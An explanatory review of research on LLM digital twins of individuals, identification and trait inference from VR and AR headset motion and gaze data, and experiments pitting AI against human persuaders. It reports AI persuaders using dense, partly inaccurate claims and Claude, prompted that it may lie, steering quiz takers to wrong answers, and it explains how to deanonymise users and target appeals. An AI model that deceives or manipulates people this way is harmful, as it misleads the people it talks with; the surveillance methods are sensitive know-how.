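A digital twin is an LLM that receives data about a real person and answers questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also completed surveys and repeated them two weeks later. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the consistency of their own answers is a realistic standard for the twins' accuracy.

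*Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reported the figure that made the study well known. On the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, the twins matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own when asked again. A 2026 revision of the study used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of the table divides each result by people's own consistency.

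| Basis of the prediction | Answers correct | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and party | 60.4% | 76% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

A rule that ignores the individual scores 75% on the relative scale, and adding demographics barely improves that score. Adding the interview does improve it, and a short interview might be enough. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

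The twins were worse at predicting choices with real money at stake. In five economic games testing things like generosity and trust, none of the twins came closer to people's choices than a prediction of the average choice.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report a much less encouraging headline figure in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new studies on people and their digital twins, which were built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer is to the person's on the response scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833.

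The twins' average accuracy was 0.748. Personas built only from demographics scored 0.746, the LLM with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins' answers reflected differences between people, by correlating them with the humans' answers to the same question. The average correlation was 0.197, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. For demographic personas, it was 0.145. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve on the best result with GPT-4.1, a correlation of 0.232.

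### How both figures can be true

The two figures measure different things, and the same twins can score well on one and badly on the other. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) shows how this happens by splitting each answer into the average answer to the question and the distance between the person's answer and that average.

If people rate chocolate at 80 out of 100 on average and visits to the dentist at 20, a model that predicts those averages for everyone will usually be fairly close, but it can't distinguish one person from another. Ahn and colleagues tested a predictor of this kind on four datasets, and it was more accurate than the LLM on all of them. On the survey that supplied the profiles for Peng's twins, the predictor was 92.6% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers, compared with 89.0% for the twins. A twin can therefore be "89% as accurate as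 the person" while capturing little that is specific to that person.

The result also depends on how the correlation is calculated. According to Peng and colleagues, the interview study originally calculated its correlations across questions for each participant. A model can score well on that measure by predicting the average answer to each question. The figure of 0.197 compares different people's answers to the same question, so predicting the average doesn't raise it.

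Digital twins can also get better at ranking people without getting more accurate. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based only on demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins built from more information about each person might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each. A persuader could use the ranking to decide whom to approach, even if every individual score is wrong.

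The interview twins did more than predict averages, since they beat guessing the most common answer by about 10 points, or 13.5 with survey answers added. Much of the remaining difference between the studies probably comes from the questions they used. The General Social Survey asks about subjects that come up when people tell their life story. Park and colleagues estimate that the transcripts contain the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions, and give some basis for inferring about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues asked mostly about things the profiles did not cover.

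*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) adds evidence for this explanation. The researchers built twins of 500 people from a large German household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. The best version reached a correlation of 0.59, about three times the mega-study's average. The survey covers work, family, spending and household equipment, where one answer often predicts another.

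In the charity example, if the predictor's mistakes are evenly balanced between the two groups, a correlation of 0.20 between the predicted and actual group means the predictor is right 60% of the time, which gives a response rate of 11%. A correlation of 0.59 means it is right about 80% of the time, which gives a response rate of 13%. Both estimates are optimistic for the twins, because they assume that the twins predict which appeal works as well as they predict answers.

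### Why richer profiles add little

People's answers vary partly at random, so no profile could predict them perfectly. Ahn and colleagues measured how much of the variation is random, using a survey that asked people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in how far people's answers were from the average persisted. The twins could therefore have predicted much of the variation, but they accounted for only about 5% of it.

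Most of what persisted was specific to the question. Some people rate nearly everything higher than others do, and this tendency made up about 6 of the 61 percentage points. The other 55 came from particular likes and opinions. Ahn gives the example of a person who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro, a combination that a personality test or an income bracket does little to predict. The twins recovered about a tenth of these question-specific differences, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

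They recovered far more on questions about support for policies than on the rest, though people's answers were about equally stable in both. This comparison can't show whether the profiles lacked the relevant information or the LLM failed to use it.

There is some evidence that the LLM failed to use information in the profiles. Ahn and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same profiles, together with other people's answers to the question, and it explained about 15% of the variation, compared with the twins' 5%. The comparison was unequal because the twins didn't have other people's answers. But a large platform would have that kind of information, because it can see how thousands of other users responded.

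Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, show that an LLM can predict people's answers better from a short profile than from a full survey transcript. They had a small LLM predict whether a person would say they would buy a product at a displayed price. It was right 57.3% of the time with the transcript and 62.3% with the profile. The profile was based on seven relevant answers, about restraint in spending and taste for unusual brands, plus rules for when each applies. People who answered the same questions twice gave the same answer 85% of the time. The test covered only 30 people and 20 products, although the gain also appeared when the researchers scored the predictions against the second set of answers.

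More training on human data doesn't reliably help either. Ahn and colleagues examined an LLM fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. One version explained 7.6% of the differences between people in those experiments but only 0.7% in 40 experiments it had not trained on. In the interview study, fine-tuning raised accuracy to 75.2%, but the training data included other people's answers to the same questions the model was tested on.

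A persuader would often have someone's online posts instead of a two-hour interview. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave LLMs people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate. Predictions were weakest for people with very high or very low scores, for whom tailoring would probably matter most. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old, so current models may make better use of the same posts.

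Of these findings, the most relevant to the manipulation loop may be that a person's earlier answers are useful for prediction. If a company has watched someone respond to similar offers for a year, its record is more like those earlier answers than like a general personality profile. Headset sensors could add to such a record, but none of these studies tested sensor data.

### Predicting the effect of a message

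Twins can also stand in for a test audience, where only the average matters. Peng and colleagues calculated that estimating a population's average answer from the twins was about as accurate as asking ten real people. A company that can afford a small survey would therefore get a more accurate estimate from one.

Predicting which of several treatments has the largest effect seems easier. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both the participants and their twins. Effect sizes in the two groups had a correlation of 0.92, although the twins' effects were typically about five times too large. Someone choosing between messages could tolerate the exaggeration if the order was right. But five experiments are very few, and the twins were less dependable when the real effect was small, which matters because a seller would usually need to detect small differences between messages.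 In one experiment, people showed almost no effect, while twins built from demographics and twins built from surveys showed clear effects in opposite directions.

Twins also tend to be more rational and better informed than people, which is a particular weakness when predicting manipulation. The default effect is people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. The twins in the mega-study showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment but none in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the LLM was probably trained on text about the famous result. A manipulator who tested a new trick on such twins might wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

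The closest test of whether AI can predict one person's reactions to different messages comes from public health. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota et al., 2026) used ratings by 301 young smokers in the United States. Each smoker had rated ten messages about quitting on five-point scales, such as how helpful the message would be during a craving. A language model acting as the smoker's "digital twin" received a profile of the smoker and the ratings for seven of the messages, then predicted the ratings for the other three.

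The best twins predicted the exact rating 45% to 49% of the time, depending on the scale. LLMs without the smoker's earlier ratings reached at most 39%, and conventional models at most 38%. When the researchers merged the five categories into positive, neutral and negative, the twins were right 66% to 75% of the time.

Part of the twins' advantage may have come from learning how generously each smoker rated messages. If someone rates seven messages as "very good", a twin can predict "very good" for the next three without distinguishing between them. The LLMs in the comparison did not have the smoker's earlier ratings. The conventional models were trained on the earlier ratings, but their only inputs were characteristics of the smoker, such as age and cigarettes smoked per day, so they could predict generosity only from those characteristics. The comparison therefore can't cleanly separate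 a habit of rating generously from a real preference for some messages. The smokers also only judged how helpful a message would be, which doesn't show whether messages chosen this way persuade people more. Experiments on tailoring can test that.

### A model of someone changing their mind

A persuader in a conversation has to predict a series of reactions, each depending on the previous ones. To collect data on this, Moore, Goodman and colleagues had GPT-5 argue with people about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid" (*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 after each of GPT-5's messages.

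A clustering program divided 84 of these conversations into two groups. In 44 of them, people's views shifted an average of 4 points towards the AI's side. In the other 40, the average shift was 44 points, most of it early, and people then drifted part of the way back. The groups mainly reflect how far people's views shifted overall, so they may not be distinct types of person. Still, a persuader who could predict whose views would shift could focus on those people and use the same message for all of them.

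Moore and colleagues then built a simulated person whose beliefs they could track. It uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which a change in the probability of one alters the others. For example, someone who becomes more convinced that short videos damage attention should also become more likely to think that social media make people stupid. When the persuader sends a message, an LLM splits it into separate claims and scores each for its use of logic, emotion and authority. The program then adjusts the beliefs, giving more weight to the kind of rhetoric this simulated person is susceptible to, and an LLM writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

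Another LLM scored how human the resulting conversations and belief changes looked, giving the Bayesian simulation 81 out of 100, real people 80, and an ordinary LLM role-playing a person 65. An AI judge may miss things a human would notice, but a second test found a more concrete difference. The researchers replaced GPT-5 with a program that only repeated either that the statement was true or that it was false. The ordinary LLM's beliefs changed more in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, while the Bayesian simulation's changed less. In one exchange about internet censorship, repetition shifted the ordinary LLM's belief by 89 points, compared with less than one point for GPT-5's arguments.

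Moore and colleagues' results limit the hopeful lesson from the Centaur experiments, that an imperfect simulator can still pick the better of two options. When they ranked six persuaders, the program that repeats itself came first or second against the two LLM-based simulations and last against the Bayesian one. A company that trained a persuader on ordinary LLMs might therefore end up with one that repeats itself. Better simulations would remove this obstacle, but Moore and colleagues warn that such simulations could help someone optimise manipulation as well as study it.

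Predicting a specific person was harder. In a further test, 76 people reported their beliefs related to one statement before and after a conversation about it, and the researchers compared each simulation's final beliefs with those of people who had started with similar beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian simulation, 0.145 for the ordinary LLM, and 0.151 when another real person with similar starting beliefs was used as the prediction. Moore and colleagues consider these differences too small to rank the methods. A persuader could practise on such a simulation but would still have to find out which argument suits a particular person.

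## What headsets and smart glasses reveal about their users

A salesperson learns which argument suits a customer partly by watching them. A headset also has to observe its wearer. It must track the position and direction of their head before it can show them anything, because it uses both to draw the scene from the right angle. It needs other data only for particular functions.

| Data stream | What the device records | What the data is for |
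|---|---|---|
| Head motion | Position and rotation, usually 60 to 144 times a second | Essential for drawing the scene |
| Hand motion | Position and rotation of two controllers, or of 26 joints in each hand | Essential for pointing, grabbing and moving an avatar's hands |
| Surroundings | Camera and depth images of the room | Essential in many devices for working out where the headset is, and in AR for keeping virtual objects in place |
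| Eye motion | Gaze direction, blinks, sometimes pupil size | Optional: selecting things by looking, and drawing sharply only where the user looks |
| Facial motion | Movements of the brows, cheeks and mouth | Optional: giving an avatar expressions |
| Full-body motion | Positions of the joints, from a suit or external cameras | Optional: moving an avatar's whole body |
| Voice | Sound from a microphone | Optional: conversation and spoken commands |
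| Heart rate | Pulse, usually from a separate wristband or chest strap | Optional: fitness, health and research |

A device may use sensor data internally without sharing it with apps. *Beyond the Headset* (Anjum and Mahmud, 2025) describes how a headset calculates its own position by combining depth-camera images with motion-sensor readings. Some headsets also use gaze data to save computing power. The eye sees fine detail only within about 6 degrees of where it points, so these headsets draw only that area sharply. *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Apple Vision Pro uses gaze for this purpose but shares with apps only which item the user has selected, while the Meta Quest Pro and Varjo XR-4 can give apps the raw gaze data.

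Measuring heart rate may not always require a separate device. *When VR Meets BCI* (Ni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that estimated heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure from a headset's motion sensors, which pick up tiny vibrations of the face.

The motion of the headset and controllers is the one data stream that users can't switch off, and it is also the easiest for others to obtain. According to *BehaVR* (Jarin, Cui and colleagues, 2023), apps on Meta's own platform need permission to read gaze, facial expressions and hand joints, but generally not to read this motion. An online game also has to send each player's motion to the other players so that her avatar moves on their screens.

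### How motion identifies a person

Nair, Guo and colleagues, including Rosenberg, showed in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023) that a short recording of someone playing a VR game can be enough to pick that person out of tens of thousands.

1. Record. The players used *Beat Saber*, a game in which they slice approaching blocks in time to music with a virtual sword in each hand. A website for comparing scores had stored about 2.7 million recordings from 55,541 players.
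2. Extract features. For the second before and the second after each cut, the researchers reduced the motion of the head and hands to summary figures, such as the highest, lowest and average position. They added 22 facts about the block and the cut, such as the angle of the sword. Each cut became a list of 232 numbers.
3. Train a classifier. They gave a machine-learning program 150 of these lists for each player, or about five minutes of play, labelled with the player's identity. The program learned which combinations of numbers were typical of which player.
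4. Match a new session. The program took cuts from a separate session, almost always on a different day, and estimated how likely each cut was to have come from each player. It then combined the estimates and chose the most likely player.

The program chose the right player 94.3% of the time with 100 seconds of motion from the new session, 73.2% with 10 seconds, and 48.5% with 2 seconds. A random guess would be right about once in 55,541 attempts.

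Body size explains part of this result. The most useful features were stand-ins for height and arm length, and Nair and colleagues estimate that the top eight supplied about 12 bits of information. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so 12 bits can distinguish about 4,000 people (2¹²), while distinguishing 55,541 takes almost 16. The remaining information must have come mostly from how people moved. The program identified players with at least 100 stored recordings more than 99.5% of the time and did much worse on those with five or fewer, which suggests that habit makes movement more distinctive.

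The program always chose from a fixed list of players, so if a stranger had put on the headset, it would still have matched them to someone on the list. A match also provides a name only if one of the recordings is already labeled with one.

A platform has little use for this method when a customer has logged in, since her account already identifies her. It is more useful when several people share a headset, when someone opens a second account, or when an outside company wants to connect a customer's behaviour in two apps. A seller could then keep what Rosenberg calls the continuity advantage even if the customer changed her username and avatar.

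### Other days, other games, other devices

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 papers on motion privacy, the newest from July 2026. Of the 62 that tried to extract private information from motion, 49 dealt with recognising people. Head motion was the most common source, used in 40 papers, followed by hand and eye motion in 28 each and facial motion in one. Combining several kinds of motion data can make recognition more accurate, and hiding one kind may not protect users if another stays exposed.

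The review doesn't calculate an average accuracy, which would mean little because 50% accuracy is no better than chance with two candidates but far better than chance with 55,000. Only one of the reviewed papers explicitly measured how accuracy changes with the number of candidates.

Accuracy usually falls as more time passes between recordings. Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, studied 183 people who met in VR once a week for a course with group discussions and building activities. When training and test data came from the same sessions, the program identified the right person from five minutes of motion 72% of the time. When it was trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two, accuracy was 49% with five minutes of motion and 78% with two sessions of about 25 minutes. Random guessing would be right about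 0.5% of the time. The program used only speeds and accelerations, so it couldn't directly measure a person's height.

The researchers also trained programs on data from one week and tested them on data from another. They measured how often a program would rank the right person above one randomly chosen alternative, where guessing would score 50%. The estimated score fell from 86% with a one-week gap to 74% with a seven-week gap. Other studies found steeper declines. *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (2023) cites one in which accuracy fell from between 89% and 95% with no delay to 42% a week later.

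A change of activity can reduce identification accuracy more than the passage of time. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (Baldoni, Benhamadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed four games with 30 players each. The best programs identified players correctly 79% to 99.7% of the time when trained on the first eight minutes of a game and tested on the next two. Accuracy was below 30% when they were trained on one game and tested on another, compared with about 3% for random guessing. The study also found that an eavesdropper without motion data could identify players within a game 82% to 84% of the time from the amount of data passing between headset and computer.

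Jarin and colleagues found a similar pattern with 20 people who each used 20 commercial apps. Accuracy in identifying users reached 100% within a single app. It was 70% to 100% in a new app with similar activities and 5% to 40% in a dissimilar one. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. Someone who swings a golf club in one app and sits in a cockpit in another gives the program few movements to compare.

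Better methods may identify people more reliably across games and devices. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that reached 78.5% across five games. The study used similarity learning, which trains a program to tell whether two recordings come from the same person rather than to recognise a fixed set of people. *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) reports that a program trained this way on one game also worked on different people, tasks and devices. The low scores across games may therefore reflect the simple classifiers in those studies as well as real changes in how people move.

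The *Beat Saber* recordings came from people's homes in more than 40 countries and from over 20 types of device, so the usual worry that laboratory conditions are too controlled doesn't apply. Their weakness is that everyone was doing the same repetitive thing, and the players were keen enough to modify the game so that they could share their scores. A shopper who wears AR glasses for ten minutes in a showroom would give a program much less data, and without controllers it might have only her head movements to analyze.

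### Age, health and politics

Researchers can adapt the methods that recognise a person to infer her characteristics, just by replacing the names in the training data with labels such as "older" and "younger". For *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (2023), Nair, Rack and colleagues surveyed 1,006 *Beat Saber* players and tried to infer 50 of their characteristics from head and hand motion. They reduced each characteristic to two groups of equal size, so a random guess would be right 50% of the time.

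| Characteristic | Correct from one recording | Correct from up to 100 recordings | Test cases (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 76.5% | 86.7% | 60 |
| Age | 64.9% | 78.3% | 60 |
| Income | 55.0% | 68.8% | 80 |
| Sex | 56.5% | 63.0% | 100 |
| Ever diagnosed with a mental health condition or disability | 52.6% | 63.0% | 100 |
| Ever diagnosed with a physical health condition or disability | 54.5% | 62.0% | 100 |
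| Political orientation | 52.0% | 58.0% | 100 |

Weak evidence adds up over many recordings. A hundred recordings together predict someone's mental health noticeably better than chance, although a single one reveals almost nothing about it. The political result is the least certain of these. Guessing by coin flip would get at least 58 out of 100 right about 7% of the time, and among 50 characteristics, a few should appear predictable by luck.

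These tests were also easier than real use. For numerical characteristics such as height, the researchers usually left out people near the middle, whom a real system would have to classify too. The test groups were equal in size, whereas more than 80% of the survey's respondents were male. Calling every respondent male would therefore have been right more often than the trained program was in the balanced test.

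Suppose 20% of a platform's users have had a mental health diagnosis, and a program correctly classifies 63% of them and 63% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, it would correctly flag 126 of the 200 with a diagnosis and wrongly flag 296 of the 800 without one. Only about 30% of the flagged users would have had a diagnosis. The program would be useless for diagnosing people, but an advertiser might still pay to reach the flagged group because diagnoses are one and a half times as common in it as among all users.

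Some of these inferences may be indirect. Nair and colleagues point out that a program might guess someone's marital status from her age, which is easier to infer from motion. The same method also inferred which headset people used with 77% accuracy and which controllers with 85%, so motion recordings contain traces of the hardware. The program that identified individuals among 55,541 people may therefore have recognised some of them partly by their headsets.

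### Attention, stress and interests

There is much less evidence on whether a persuader could use these devices to tell how a customer is reacting. Of the 62 papers in the review by Ibragimov and colleagues, seven inferred mental or emotional states such as attention and stress, and three inferred behaviour, intentions or preferences.

Gaze is the most promising source, because it at least shows what someone is looking at. Maynard and colleagues put the typical error of a VR eye tracker at 2 to 3 degrees, which is about 7 to 10 centimetres on an object two metres away. A tracker with that error can show which car a customer is looking at, but not which word on its price tag.

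It is harder to establish what a user's gaze means. Maynard and colleagues list studies that link where people look, and for how long, to mental workload, emotional responses, personality, neurological conditions and interests. All of those studies took place outside immersive settings. Maynard and colleagues expect the links to hold in VR because the processes of attention are the same. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how accurate such inferences would be in VR.

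The researchers also imagine an app that shows advertisements for debt relief, detects that a user keeps looking at them and infers that she has money problems. Their experiments measured how accurately an app could locate a person's gaze but did not test inferences like this one. A user might look at such an advertisement because it is bright or badly spelled, or because her brother is in debt.

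### From a signal to a state of mind

Research on biosignals can support three claims: that a signal differs between groups on average, that a program can use it to classify an individual, or that it reveals a specific emotion or belief. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

A real difference between the averages of two groups may still be a poor guide to any one person. Suppose stressed people have an average pulse of 80 beats a minute and calm people 75, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. By Lehr's rule, a study would need only 64 people in each group to detect the difference (16 × 10² / 5²). But a program with only one person's pulse to go on could do no better than to call everyone above 77.5 stressed, and it would be right about 60% of the time if pulses follow a bell curve. For it to be right 90% of the time, the averages would have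 to be about 26 beats apart.

Even an accurate classifier may not have detected an emotion. Jarin and colleagues trained programs to identify people from the facial movements that psychologists associate with emotions such as happiness. Success at that task shows that people's faces move in distinctive ways, not that a program can tell when someone is happy. A smile may not indicate happiness, since a customer may smile at a salesperson out of politeness.

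Ni and colleagues make one of the strongest claims in this field. Their system reconstructs signals related to brain activity from vibrations around the eyes, then uses them to infer which image the wearer is perceiving. Even a perfect version would reveal only which image had the wearer's attention, not what the wearer thought of its subject.

Pulse and pupil size are ambiguous because each has many causes. The heart beats faster during fear, anger and delight, but also after climbing stairs or drinking coffee, and it can speed up in VR because users are swinging their arms or ducking. A pulse also takes several seconds to rise and settle, and by then the salesperson may have moved on to another subject.

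Pupils respond most strongly to light. If a virtual salesperson opens the bonnet of a car and the customer looks into the dark engine compartment, her pupils will widen whether or not she cares about engines. They also widen with mental effort, so they might widen again when she works out the monthly payments. Emotional arousal widens them too, whether the surprise is pleasant or unpleasant, so a shocking price could have the same effect as a thrilling top speed.

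A headset could rule out some of these explanations. It controls the brightness of its display, so software could estimate how much of a change in pupil size was due to light. The software could also compare a customer's pulse with her usual pulse and use the motion sensors to check whether she had just been moving. These corrections would help isolate arousal, but they wouldn't show whether she was attracted or alarmed.

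A seller could learn whether users' pupils tend to widen before a sale without inferring what the users feel. The more causes a signal has, though, the more sales the seller would need to find a pattern. Finding one wouldn't show that acting on the signal persuades anyone. Researchers have begun to test that by giving a persuasive chatbot data on heart rate and pupil size.

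## Experiments that set AI against human persuaders

Sensors can only add to an AI's existing conversational skill, so it matters how that skill compares with a person's. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI and human persuaders in four studies between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 participants. They preregistered each study, publicly recording their plans before collecting data.

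In the first three studies, a program randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a non-political control chat. Participants didn't know whether their partner was human. The persuaders argued for one of ten positions on British policy. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had instructions to rely on information. The human experts competed for £1,000 bonuses. The table shows how many more points the AI moved participants than each human group did.

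| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Members of the public, recruited online | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | World-championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Recruits from a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations each | 5.9 |

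Skill clearly mattered, since the debaters moved people 3.6 points more than the random laypeople did, but AI beat the debaters by a larger margin than that. The canvassers did worse than the debaters despite their experience, perhaps because they mostly speak to people in their job and had to type in the study.

The AI won over 48% of people who initially opposed a policy, while the human groups won over 24% to 34%. No individual human appears to have matched the AI's average. That finding relies on a statistical model of how much persuaders differ, because each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's skill precisely.

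The humans' choice of strategy doesn't seem to explain the gap. The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

### Slowing the AI down

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing the conditions for both the AI and the debaters.

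Researchers gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Coaching produced at most a small improvement. The coached debaters wrote slightly longer messages but spent even more time on each one, at 110 seconds.

The researchers also limited the AI's messages to human length and speed. Prompts alone couldn't hold the models to a word count, so each day they adjusted the length they asked for to bring the overall average towards a target of 51 words. If messages in the first third of the conversations had averaged 60 words, they would have asked for 46.5 in the rest. The limited AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message.

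The unlimited AI finished 4.1 points ahead of the coached debaters and 4.2 points ahead of the AI with limits on speed and length. Participants were randomly assigned to the two versions of the AI, so the limits must have caused the gap between them. The experiment can't show whether speed or length mattered more, because it changed both together.

Even at a human pace, the AI tied with coached world-class debaters, which shows that it does more than overwhelm people with text.

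### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by giving people more information. To test this, they used an automated system to extract and check the factual claims in the conversations. They call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its claim density. The unlimited AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the limited AI about 12.

Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The researchers measured claim density on a logarithmic scale, so tripling the number of claims from 4 to 12 goes with about as much extra persuasion as tripling it from 12 to 36. With claim density held constant, humans were only 0.9 points less persuasive than AI, with an interval from 3.0 points less persuasive to 1.1 points more.

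This part of the evidence is correlational. The researchers randomised the limits on speed and length, but not the number of claims. Persuaders who make many claims may also be better prepared or more fluent. Participants could end a conversation after the second turn, so receptive listeners may have stayed longer and heard more claims. The 89% also describes 13 averages, which usually fit a pattern much more closely than individual conversations do.

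Some details favour the researchers' explanation. The number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words. Limiting the AI lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 or 7. Those smaller drops could simply reflect participants' dislike of waiting a minute and a half for a reply. A cleaner experiment would vary the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same.

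It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. The AI's success would then be closer to manipulation, because the listener's reasoning would play little part.

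The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. Since people also barely noticed inaccuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend on whoever builds and deploys the AI.

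Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The policy conversations fit that description in form, because every claim appeared on the screen. But 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation is one every 23 seconds, which leaves people little time to inspect any of them.

### Donations

The fourth study measured donations, because people can change their opinion about a policy without giving anything up. Participants talked about Save the Children with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, while a control group talked about something else. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

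Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave about 13 pence more on average.

In the donation study, the researchers told the AI to give information about what an individual donation achieves, an approach that earlier work had found effective at getting people to act. The petition experiments tested a different kind of information, about the issue itself, which produced the fewest signatures, so the two results need not conflict. The canvassers had no assigned strategy, so the donation study compared a strong model using a tested method with professionals using their own judgement.

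Participants also rated their partners on seven techniques that might encourage giving, such as helping someone plan a donation or making them expect to regret refusing. The AI scored higher on all seven. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that people who felt convinced gave their partner high marks for everything, so the ratings can't show which technique worked.

The stakes were low because participants were dividing a bonus they had just received, while the firm's real donors had given about £36 each on average, presumably from their own money. The result shows that AI can influence a real financial decision, but it may not apply to a monthly direct debit or the purchase of a car.

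### How long the effects lasted

The researchers contacted the policy participants again five to ten months later, in a follow-up they hadn't preregistered. Most of the effect had disappeared, whether the persuader was an AI or a human.

| | Effect straight after the conversation (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 | 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (interval −1.1 to 1.9) |

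AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans, and its effect didn't fade faster than theirs. This slightly surprised the researchers, because people who hear a rapid series of long messages have less chance to think of objections, and opinions formed with less thought usually fade sooner.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect still detectable months later can't come entirely from people telling researchers what they want to hear. This is a fair point about the part of the effect that lasted, but the six-sevenths that disappeared could still include some answers meant to please the researchers, along with real changes of mind that people later forgot or reversed.

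The effect on donations was no longer detectable when participants received a second £1 bonus about four and a half months later. This may not matter for a one-off charity appeal or a car sale, where the persuader needs someone's agreement only once. A campaign that wants someone's vote in six months would have to talk to them again, and these studies don't show whether repeated conversations would add to the effect or merely restore it.

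### True and false answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used a quiz instead of policy questions. Quiz questions have correct answers, so the researchers could measure whether a persuader left people better or worse informed. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others discussed each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or with one of 354 people who earned money by getting them to choose an assigned answer. The assigned answer was randomly selected to be right or wrong, and the researchers told Claude in its prompt that it was playing a game in which it could lie.

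| Persuader's goal | Correct answers, working alone | With a human persuader | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| The wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was better than the human persuaders at leading quiz takers to both right and wrong answers. Its advantage was small for right answers, partly because most quiz takers would have chosen them anyway. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 had a clear advantage over humans only for wrong answers. That study had no new human persuaders and instead compared DeepSeek with those from the earlier study.

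Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by roughly a point with each later one. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had firmly kept a right answer against Claude's advice, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6% before. Resisting a human persuader in the same way made almost no difference to how often they followed that person's later advice.

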